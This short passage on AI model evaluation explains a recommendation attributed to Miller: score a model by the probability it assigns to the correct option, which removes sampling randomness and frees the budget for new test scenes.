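When a model answers directly and researchers can see the probability it gives each option, they don't need repeats. Miller recommends using the probability of the correct answer as the score, which removes the randomness of sampling. Researchers can then use the whole budget for new scenes.
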